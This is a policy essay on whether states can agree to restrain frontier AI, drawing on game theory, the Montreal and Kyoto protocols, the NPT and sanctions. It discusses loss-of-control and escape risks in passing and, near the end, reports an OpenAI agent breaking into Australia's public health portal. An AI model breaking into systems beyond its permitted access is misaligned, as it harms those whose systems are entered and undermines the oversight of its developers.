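*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses and still develops superintelligence first does so safely. Pausing therefore lowers the overall danger even if the rival keeps racing, a possibility that Tan rules out.

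Suppose two equally capable states know fairly well what building superintelligence requires and expect the winner to take everything. By the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause becomes stable, meaning that neither state gains by breaking it, once the harm from losing control would be about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. A mutual race also remains stable until the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value, so between the two thresholds the outcome depends on trust. When the states are less certain what superintelligence requires, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can count on succeeding if it races.

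A gap between the two states changes their incentives. The leader can accept a pause, but the laggard is tempted to use it to overtake the leader, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Under the first set of assumptions, a state far behind would join a pause only if the harm from losing control reached about 4.2 times the value of winning safely.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that are developing AI and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady, slower rate, and the chance of disaster grows with the gap between the more advanced system and what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. At high levels, racing is not an equilibrium. Only the more advanced system creates the danger,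 so a leader that slows down is immediately safer, and it can speed up again if its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

In their model, however, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, so better safety research does not by itself ensure restraint.

These models differ mainly on whether a state that holds back makes itself any safer while its rival continues. A state with a clear lead probably does, at least until the rival catches up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American AI models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, the United States could reduce the immediate danger by slowing down, but China would reduce it much less by slowing down alone. None of the game-theoretic models can establish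 which game the two governments are playing, because that depends on what they believe about the risk and the prize. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers and is a reasonable assumption for a model, but it is weak evidence of how officials in Washington or Beijing see the matter.

### Free-riding among many states

Free-riding becomes harder to avoid with more than two states. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that nobody can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in it. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given what the others do.

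Imagine ten identical states. A state that restrains itself gives up 5, but each of the ten, including itself, gains 2. If only one state restrains itself, it loses 3 overall. If all ten do, each gains 20 − 5 = 15, which is the best result for the group.

Yet only three of them will form a stable agreement. Two members would each get 4 − 5 = −1, so two states wouldn't form one. Three members each get 6 − 5 = 1. If one left, the other two would stop as well and the leaver would get 0 instead of 1, so all three stay. A fourth state would get 8 − 5 = 3 as a member but 6 as an outsider, because the other three would continue without it. The three members together get 3 and the seven outsiders get 42. That total of 45 is less than a third of the 150 that universal restraint would produce.

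Barrett's more elaborate models also show that self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. States deal with each other for decades, so they can punish a defector later. Much larger agreements could hold if every member threatened to abandon the treaty as soon as one left. But carrying out this threat would hurt the members themselves, so a potential defector may not believe it. Barrett allowed only punishments that the members would still want to carry out when the time came.

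Because so few states can build frontier models, the United States and China may benefit from restraint even with fewer than eight partners. But a small agreement is much less valuable if outsiders can catch up while its members hold back.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known environmental treaty to escape this trap protects the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift up through the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, spray cans. Researchers had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer.

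*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how the United States and Europe responded differently to the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. An executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative", but American consumers took it seriously and cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols, at little expense. European governments refused to follow. The British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), another large producer, and CFC exports mattered to the country's trade.

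Diplomats made little progress until the mid-1980s. In 1983 the United States started to support international controls, but it asked other countries only to adopt the aerosol ban it already had at home. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. A major scientific assessment the following year warned that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone.

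DuPont came to support an international freeze on CFC emissions in 1986. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear but offers several likely ones. CFCs were not especially profitable, the company cared about its reputation, and it was making progress on substitutes that it could expect to sell around the world if other countries restricted CFCs too. DuPont also warned that production might move to countries outside a treaty. European officials suspected that American companies had developed the substitutes in secret.

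Inside the Reagan administration, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted strict controls and the budget office opposed them. The President's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument with a study that found the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. The EPA estimated that an international agreement would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits and cost it $21 billion. Acting alone would still have brought $1,373 billion in benefits for the same cost.

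By those figures, the United States was in none of the three games above, because restraint benefited it whatever other countries did. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' emissions were growing and American action alone would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA expected half the ozone layer to disappear by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent with an international agreement.

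Other governments needed more persuading. At Montreal in September 1987 the Americans wanted a cut of 95 per cent and the European Community wanted a freeze. They settled on a cut of 50 per cent by 1998. The US Senate approved the protocol unanimously in March 1988.

The negotiators also dealt with free-riding directly. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the protocol, and later to restrict other trade with them. An outsider could therefore no longer expect to take over the production that members gave up and sell them the chemicals. In the ten-state example, a state gives up 3 by joining, however many others have joined. Suppose an outsider loses 0.5 for each member that limits trade with it. When there are three members, a state loses only 1.5 by staying out, so a fourth won't join. Once there are seven, it loses 3.5, and the remaining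 states all want to join. Such trade limits work best when the members include most of the market.

Developing countries had a different objection. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. The protocol let developing countries increase their CFC consumption, up to a limit, for ten years before they had to cut it. In 1990 governments added the Multilateral Fund, initially $400 million according to Sunstein, through which richer members pay for poorer ones to switch from CFCs. The health benefits alone would not have justified the expense for many developing countries, partly because the skin cancer risk falls mainly on people with light skin.

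The Montreal Protocol became stricter over time. In London in 1990, governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and ICI, having seen a market for its own substitutes, no longer opposed the phase-out. By the time Sunstein wrote, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent. Every member of the UN has since joined.

### Kyoto

Ten years after Montreal, governments tried something similar for greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The American target was 7 per cent. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

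In July 1997 the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. It opposed any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Practical Climate Change Policy* notes, never submitted it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

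Sunstein compared the American figures for the two treaties. He used the EPA's figures for Montreal, in 1985 dollars, and estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto, in 1990 dollars.

| Treaty | Who complies | Benefits to the US ($bn) | Costs to the US ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | All parties | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal | US alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto | All parties | 12 | 325 |
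| Kyoto | US alone | 0 | 325 |

Kyoto's benefits look so small because the treaty would have done little about warming. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by 0.03 °C by 2100, since emissions from developing countries would keep growing and past emissions would stay in the atmosphere. The cost estimate is less certain, ranging from $91 billion with worldwide trading of emission permits to $852 billion with no effective trading, and the Clinton administration had published much lower figures. Sunstein claims only that influential Americans of both parties saw the deal in roughly these terms, not that any of these numbers is correct.

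If they were right, the United States would have been worse off under Kyoto even if every other party had complied. Game theorists call this position deadlock, because the state prefers no agreement to one that everyone keeps. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit the American position on either protocol.

Many of the governments that accepted Kyoto gave up little. Russia promised to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, but they had already fallen to about 70 per cent of that level, and it could expect to sell its spare permits. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 8 per cent, but reunification and the collapse of East German industry had already cut them by 10 per cent. Countries that still had to cut their emissions had a poor record. Canada, for example, promised a 6 per cent cut, but by 2003 its emissions had risen by 24 per cent.

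### Why one treaty worked better than the other

The evidence that the United States expected to gain from the ozone agreement goes beyond the fact that it joined, because the Council of Economic Advisers and the EPA made their calculations before it committed itself. Explanations from national interest often lack such evidence. People who took part in the decision also remembered the Council's study as a breakthrough.

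This evidence still covers only one government and two treaties, as Sunstein acknowledges. He also points out that, on the estimates of the time, Montreal was good for the whole world and Kyoto was not, so a perfectly altruistic United States might have made the same two choices. The best answer to this objection is that American officials were counting American deaths and costs.

Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein's comparison played down the differences between the two problems. CFCs came from a small industry and had a limited range of uses. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, transport, farming and much else, so far more people have to change what they do. This partly explains why the costs were higher, and to that extent it supports Sunstein. But it also means there are more companies to lobby against a treaty and more activities to monitor, which a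 single cost estimate does not capture.

Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found that the Montreal Protocol increased research on alternatives to CFCs. This counts against a more serious objection, that cheap substitutes were ready before 1987 and the protocol mostly formalised what companies were about to do anyway. An earlier version of the paper compared CFC substitutes with molecules that have similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. After the agreement, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to that comparison group, and scientific articles by 500 per cent. According to a summary of the study, almost all the innovation came after the protocol.

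This can be reconciled with DuPont's change of mind in 1986. A company may know enough to expect substitutes without having done the expensive work of developing them, and it may also keep early results out of patents and journals. But Dugoua's finding weakens the idea that governments must wait until restraint is cheap, because a modest first agreement can make a stricter one affordable. In 1987 the Americans needed a cost that looked bearable, and $21 billion did when set against benefits 170 times as large.

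Public opinion also differed. Skin cancer is easy to picture, and giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice. The treaties differed too. Montreal limited trade with countries that stayed out and gave developing countries extra time and money, while Kyoto had no trade limits and exempted developing countries. Montreal's terms probably explain why nearly every country joined better than they explain why the United States wanted the treaty in the first place. Similar terms would hardly have got Kyoto through the Senate, which objected to the costs as well as the exemptions.

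### Would restraint on AI pay?

The costs of an agreement to limit frontier AI look more like Kyoto's than Montreal's. Finke assumes that governments negotiating one would expect unrestricted AI to bring a large, lasting rise in economic growth, which they would have to postpone. Frontier models are also the main business of the companies that build them, whereas CFCs were a minor part of DuPont's. No developer has a proven substitute to sell, such as an equally capable model that is demonstrably under control.

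Some of those companies have nevertheless asked for restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support. Their position somewhat resembles that of DuPont in 1986, which also wanted its competitors to face the same rules. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics see a similar motive, since government limits might protect the profits of leading companies.

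The possible benefits of restraint on AI are much harder to estimate than those of the Montreal Protocol. The EPA could project skin cancer deaths and put a value on them, but the UN's scientific panel has declined to say how likely a severe loss of control is. National interest does favour restraint more clearly for AI than for climate change in one respect, because the two countries most likely to lose control of an AI system would not be shielded from the consequences, whereas the largest emitters had relatively little to fear from moderate warming. On the figures that Sunstein cites, it would cost the United States 0.45 per cent of its national income and China 0.22 per cent, against nearly 5 per cent for India.

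American opponents of a slowdown usually talk about China more than about risk. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), by the head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quotes President Trump's July 2026 remark about AI: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reported similar views from Washington after Amodei's proposal. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there could be no moratorium without losing the edge over China. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", pointing to plans by the Chinese company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. Amodei also rejects a complete stop, partly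 because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The two-state example supports this argument against stopping alone, because stopping alone is the worst outcome at every level of risk in the table. But the example does not support rejecting an agreement under which China stops too. Anyone who rejects such an agreement must believe either that China would cheat undetected or that racing is better for the United States than mutual restraint. The second belief implies that the risk is small or the prize is enormous.

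Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the prize for winning a race to superintelligence is enormous, the risks of racing are too. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. On those assumptions, they argue, a state about to lose the race has a strong motive to start a war before it loses, and any system powerful enough to defeat a great power would be extremely dangerous to its own developer if it escaped control. They therefore see the race as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, as others do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, so it should not treat the rival's speed as fixed. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also rate the risks of both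 war and loss of control as high if the United States races for global dominance, though this is their judgement rather than a measurement.

Tan's model is the best answer to these critics. A state can agree that loss of control would destroy even the winner and still race if it believes its rival will build the system anyway. The shared danger gives both states a reason to want an agreement, but gives neither a reason to stop first.

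A lead in AI may also be worth less than the rhetoric suggests. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slight lead in models would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that it would keep this advantage if it slowed research while continuing to use AI widely. (The supercomputer estimates cited by the UN panel imply a ratio of five.) If Parrack is right, the United States might be able to accept a limited slowdown even if China did not join. Lifland doubts that this would be enough, because learning to control superintelligent AI could take many years and the American lead is much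 shorter than that.

It is uncertain whether governments are coming to see the risk as larger. Roussel and colleagues think they are, citing open letters from scientists, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety test results with the government. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The evidence of growing concern is stronger for scientists and the public than for the governments that would sign a treaty.

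China's calculation also differs from America's, because restraint would tend to preserve the existing order. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. Chinese experts quoted by Qi thought that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who don't were both trying to contain China. In the two-state example, suppose that mutual restraint is worth 40 to the leader but only 25 to the follower. The leader prefers it to a mutual race once the risk passes about 7 per cent. The follower prefers it only once the risk reaches about 17 per cent, and is tempted to cheat until the risk reaches 34 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, the leader would want a treaty and the follower would refuse it unless someone improved the offer.

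## Rewards and penalties for reluctant states

A state that would lose by joining an agreement may still join if others pay it, protect it or penalise it for staying out. In the earlier example of the leader and the follower, at a 15 per cent risk of disaster, a mutual race is worth 27.5 to each, while mutual restraint is worth 40 to the leader and 25 to the follower. The leader gains 12.5 from restraint and the follower loses 2.5, so both would be better off than in a race if the leader paid the follower 5. At a 10 per cent risk, a mutual race is worth 35 to each. The follower would then need at least 10 to agree, but the leader gains only 5 from restraint. An agreement would need contributions from other states that benefit, or some way of making the race less attractive to the follower.

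A reward for joining an agreement is called a side payment, and it can consist of money, technology, trade access or protection. It can bring a state into an agreement, but it does little to prevent cheating. At a 15 per cent risk, a follower that secretly races while the leader holds back gets a payoff of 61.5. An honest follower would get only 37.5, even if the leader gave it the leader's whole gain of 12.5.

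### What each tool costs and when it is credible

If the reward is money or technology, the donor bears the cost. The offer is credible if the donor will still have a reason to pay after the recipient has complied, which is easier to arrange with instalments than with a single large payment. The recipient must also expect to lose the reward if it refuses. Technology, such as a reactor or a shipment of chips, can also make the recipient better able to break the agreement.

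A state that guarantees another's security pays for troops and risks fighting someone else's war. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) argues that allies judge such guarantees largely by the conventional forces deployed locally, since written promises are often vague and no world government can enforce them.

Excluding a state from trade hurts the member states too, because their companies lose customers and suppliers. Members are more likely to carry out the exclusion if it also protects their own industries from outside competitors, as the Montreal Protocol's trade limits did.

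A threat that works takes almost no resources, because nobody has to carry it out. If it fails, the state that made it must either back down or commit resources to sanctions or a military strike. Governments can make threats more credible by writing the penalties into law. They also have to convince the target that the penalties will end if it complies. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, that the United States has badly damaged its credibility in this respect. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its government. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to its nuclear deal.

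### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have used all four tools to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) mainly offers technology. Under the treaty, the nuclear states promise not to pass on their weapons, and the other members promise not to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, the non-nuclear members get help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise, with no deadline, that the nuclear states will negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

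Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was at first more of a signal than a barrier. France and China, which already had the bomb, initially stayed out, as did several states with weapons programmes. Members could use their right to civilian technology to build plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and stop just short of a weapon. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa started weapons programmes between 1970, when the treaty took effect, and 1976.

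India's nuclear test in 1974 led other governments to supplement the treaty's promises with pressure. Exporting countries listed items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and began meeting as a group that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and the Soviet Union pressured their allies, who, according to Asterisk, had to give up their nuclear ambitions if they wanted protection.

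The superpowers had a common interest in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, the political scientist Andrew Coe argues that if either superpower had let its friends acquire the bomb, the other would have done the same, and both would have lost influence. Miller puts more weight on American fears, after China's test in 1964, that each new nuclear state would prompt others to follow. On either account, the two rivals accepted the burden of restraining third countries because they expected to benefit themselves.

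### Pressure on allies

Protection alone often failed to satisfy the states that received it. Gene Gerzhoy counted 27 states under American protection during the Cold War, of which 12 explored or pursued nuclear weapons. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that an ally in a dangerous region wants its own bomb as insurance because it can never be sure that its protector will stay. In his account, the protector has to threaten to withdraw its military support to stop the ally, and promise to keep providing it if the ally complies. This works better the more the ally depends on the protector's forces. Gerzhoy tests the explanation with a detailed history of West Germany from 1954 to 1969.

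West Germany's leaders were still interested in the bomb even though the country had a treaty guarantee and hosted American nuclear weapons and hundreds of thousands of American troops. Gerzhoy found that they gave up on it only under a combination of American threats and assurances. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, considered the history convincing but thought it left unclear how much assurance is enough. For example, West German interest in the bomb revived when President Johnson dropped plans for a NATO nuclear force under shared control, despite the presence of American troops.

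Lanoszka objects that threatening to abandon an ally could increase its desire for nuclear weapons if it wants them because it fears abandonment. Lanoszka thinks a protector has better leverage when the ally depends on it for trade and technology.

The documents on South Korea partly support this. In 1975 the South Korean government planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, although it had already joined the NPT. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memo from Lodal and Elliott to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, described a plan to warn South Korea that it might lose an American loan for a power reactor, and to offer support for South Korea's participation in a shared regional plant. France did not object to a cancellation as long as someone repaid its company about $4 million, but nobody had settled who would pay.

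In October, South Korea refused to cancel the reprocessing plant. A month later, Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, recommended a firmer warning: the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in reactor credits. They suspected that South Korea expected the Americans to back down. Congressional committees had already made the threat more believable by saying they were unlikely to approve the credits unless South Korea cancelled the plant. The plan explicitly ruled out threatening the security relationship, but American diplomats would still stress how much the issue mattered to relations between the two countries.

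The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) reports that Canada also applied pressure, telling South Korea that it could not sell the country reactors without an assurance that the plant would not go ahead. Canada and South Korea signed an agreement in January 1976. A CIA report quoted in Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* says that President Park ended the negotiations with France that month to avoid friction with the United States, and suspended the weapons programme in December.

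*The Failed Plan* (Han, 2023) concludes from the American archives that the promise of civilian nuclear cooperation was decisive. Han argues that studies crediting American military promises show only that the promises and the South Korean retreat came at about the same time. That criticism is fair, but the CIA's explanation points to the alliance. American warnings also went further than the 1975 plan. In 1976 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told South Korea that the United States would review their whole relationship if South Korea insisted on developing nuclear weapons. South Korea depended on the United States for both its defence and its reactors, so it had reason to fear losing either.

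Taiwan was even more dependent on the United States, but inspectors were still needed and the United States had to intervene repeatedly. Burr (2007) recounts in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* that Taiwanese officials promised in 1976 to stop all work on extracting plutonium. A few months later, inspectors found what looked like an attempt to hide an exit from a reactor's fuel pond. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed in 1977 to shut the reactor down, but the following year another team found signs of a secret enrichment programme. Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", then promised not to develop nuclear weapons. In the late 1980s Taiwan tried again to extract plutonium in secret, and the United States stopped it again.

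### Why sanctions work better as threats

Nuclear sanctions have a poor record if judged only by the cases in which the United States imposed them. By Miller's count, they stopped a weapons programme already under way in only 3 of 22 cases. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that this count misses most of the effect of sanctions. A government that depends on the United States and expects sanctions won't start a nuclear weapons programme, so it never appears among the 22. Those that go ahead either have little to lose or are determined to get the bomb.

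Miller tested the argument using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and detailed case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. American threats became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress passed laws requiring penalties. Since then, no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a nuclear weapons programme, while several less dependent states have. South Korea and Taiwan fit the theory because they began their programmes before they had reason to expect sanctions. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down because the penalties were heavier than they had expected.

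In the roundtable, Miller accepts that the book's evidence is mainly about what governments did, with little on what their leaders thought. Exporters also tightened their rules in the same period, but Miller replies that those rules applied widely, so they cannot easily explain why American allies in particular stopped launching programmes. That seems right, although some of those allies may have lost interest for reasons of their own.

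Rewards can sometimes work as well as penalties. Coe argues that the two are mirror images, and that American offers to France and Pakistan failed because both countries expected to get the benefits whatever they did. Miller agrees that rewards can be useful and thinks a stronger formal alliance might have changed Pakistan's decision.

### India, Pakistan and Israel

Three states that never joined the NPT acquired nuclear weapons. One of them, India, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada. According to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, Canada had warned that it would reconsider nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian reactors to make a nuclear explosive, but Prime Minister Indira Gandhi dismissed the concern as "hypothetical". Canada had already delivered the reward, and its threat to withhold further help was too weak to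 prevent the test.

Pakistan accepted sanctions in the late 1970s rather than give up its pursuit of nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and made stopping Pakistan's nuclear programme a lower priority. Israel built its first nuclear weapon secretly in 1967 and has never openly tested one. Miller suggests that such secrecy keeps the issue off the political agenda and makes other states less likely to build their own weapons in response.

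The United States later waived sanctions on both India and Pakistan. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed in response to India's test, allowed its members to sell civilian nuclear technology to India even though India had not joined the NPT. India thus received much of what the treaty offers its members while keeping its weapons. Other states could reasonably conclude that a large enough country can wait out the penalties.

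### Which tools governments have used on AI

Governments already use some of these tools on AI, but mostly for purposes other than safety. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes the aim as maintaining the American advantage in AI. China could not have ended the restrictions by promising to limit its frontier models, so they were not a penalty for refusing to.

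Chip access came closer to being a reward in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and let some of them buy more chips if they met security conditions. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. In December 2025 the United States was evidently willing to trade chip access for money. President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

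The best-developed proposal for using such tools to secure restraint is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would impose economic sanctions and chip export controls on those that refused to join. Members would have to keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Monitoring partly answers the problem of India's reactor, because a country could receive computing capacity without being free to train whatever it liked. But inspectors would need continuing access, at least until engineers had developed tamper-resistant controls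 for the chips.

As a reward, access to models costs less to provide than chips, and the provider can withdraw it overnight. That makes it useful for enforcement but worrying for a country whose hospitals or ministries rely on it. Access is also a weaker incentive if the country can download a comparable model from somebody else. Habib and Lord made the same point about reactors in 1975, warning that American leverage over South Korea fell as other suppliers became available. Some companies have voluntarily let British and American government institutes test models before release, but not as a reward for joining a treaty.

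Sharing the economic gains from AI is still mainly a proposal. China has promised to help developing countries build AI capacity, but has not made this help conditional on limits to frontier development. One weakness of a promise to share future profits is that the largest payments would come due after AI had made the leading country much richer and more powerful, when it would least need the recipients' cooperation. Payments that begin early, or go through a fund the donor does not control, would be more credible.

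Closing markets has a partial precedent in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model whose provider breaks the rules, wherever the provider is based. But the Act regulates companies and does not penalise countries for staying out of an agreement. A coalition of most rich countries could go further and shut out developers from non-member states. That would hurt a company that depends on foreign customers, but would matter much less to a government building AI for its armed forces or a developer that kept its best model for internal use. Customs officers also cannot stop an open-weight model at the border as they can a shipment of CFCs.

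Threatened sabotage is the most dangerous of the proposals. Barnett and Scher describe a situation in which states hold back because each expects its rivals to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. The threat works only if states can see and interfere with one another's projects. Security would have to keep terrorists from stealing a model without keeping rival governments out. Large data centres currently make this arrangement more feasible, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change, and they rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

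This scenario comes from analysts, and no government has declared it as policy. Israel set a precedent for using force when it bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An American attack on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese attack on an American one, would be far riskier for the attacker.

If Miller is right about dependence, nearly all these tools would work better on other countries than on the United States or China. Many governments need imported chips and have no frontier developer to protect. The two leading powers have large home markets and nuclear weapons, and no other country guarantees their security. Rewards and penalties could therefore help extend a US-Chinese agreement to other countries, much as the superpowers extended the nuclear bargain to their allies, but they are much less likely to force either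 power into an agreement.

### The fairness objection

Countries without frontier developers have good reason to distrust such an agreement. Joining would mean giving up a technology that others already have, and could make a temporary disadvantage permanent. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, for instance, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that amount. A country without a comparable model could no longer legally train one, while existing models could stay in use.

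The NPT drew a similar line, recognising as nuclear states only those that had tested a weapon before 1967. The nuclear states were also slow to keep their promise to negotiate on disarmament. When the Cold War ended, more than twenty years after they made it, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them, according to Asterisk. Unequal treatment caused resentment among allies too. In 1975 South Korea's acting foreign minister asked the American ambassador why the United States had not opposed similar plants in Japan.

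Supporters of a limit can reply that the leading countries would give up the most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under their plan. A poor country with no realistic prospect of building a frontier model would lose little and would be safer. This argument is reasonable but less persuasive for countries such as India or France, which might build one. It also gives no reason why the countries that created most of the danger should keep most of the benefits.

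Benefit-sharing is a better answer if the agreement fixes the amounts and dates in advance, which the disarmament promise did not do. For example, a treaty could guarantee every member a certain amount of computing capacity each year, and release the leading countries' partners from their obligations if that capacity did not arrive. That would make the promise more credible, but it would also give everyone a way out of the limits.

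Countries also want a say in how frontier AI is controlled. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that American companies and the White House are deciding this without the governments of the Global South. Rich countries can be left out too. Görgen reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June 2026, and that the company learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September.

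The plan by Scher and colleagues would begin with an executive council of only the United States and China, and the council could admit other countries later. A small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes, but everyone else has to trust two governments that made the agreement for their own reasons. The Montreal Protocol's fund gives developing and industrialised countries equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. An AI agreement could have a small council set the technical limits and a broader body, like the fund's committee, control the money and computing capacity. Smaller countries would still have little influence over the limits.

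## Assurance that rivals will comply

Any agreement on frontier AI would depend on its members to keep it, and the United States and China do not trust each other to do so. Trust is the belief that a rival would keep its word even if it could break it unnoticed, whereas assurance is the expectation that a rival will keep its word because others would notice a breach in time to respond. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an AI agreement can work without trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and has serious enough consequences to make compliance the better choice. Governments get this assurance through verification, which is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement.

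### How much detection is enough

In the two-state example with a 15 per cent risk of disaster, each state gets 40 if both hold back. A state that cheats gets 61.5 if its rival never notices, but 27.5 if the rival notices immediately and starts racing too. If the chance of detection is *d*, a state that cheats gets 61.5 − 34*d* on average. When *d* exceeds about 63 per cent, this average is below 40, so a state does better to comply even if it distrusts its rival.

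Verification can therefore be quite imperfect. Three methods that each had only a 30 per cent chance of exposing a cheat would together have a 66 per cent chance if they worked independently. In practice the combined chance may be lower, because a well-hidden site might defeat all three.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls as the risk of disaster rises, from 86 per cent at a 10 per cent risk to about 38 per cent at a 20 per cent risk. It is higher for a state that gains less from the agreement. At a 15 per cent risk, the follower that values mutual restraint at only 25 would accept it if the leader paid it 5, but would then cheat unless the chance of detection was above 93 per cent.

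How soon a rival detects cheating matters as much as how likely it is to detect it. Suppose the rival notices so late that the cheat keeps half its advantage and gets 44.5. Since that is more than 40, even certain detection would not deter cheating. The rival also has to act on what it finds, which governments may be reluctant to do if the evidence is ambiguous or if they want to save the treaty.

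### Why arms control is rare

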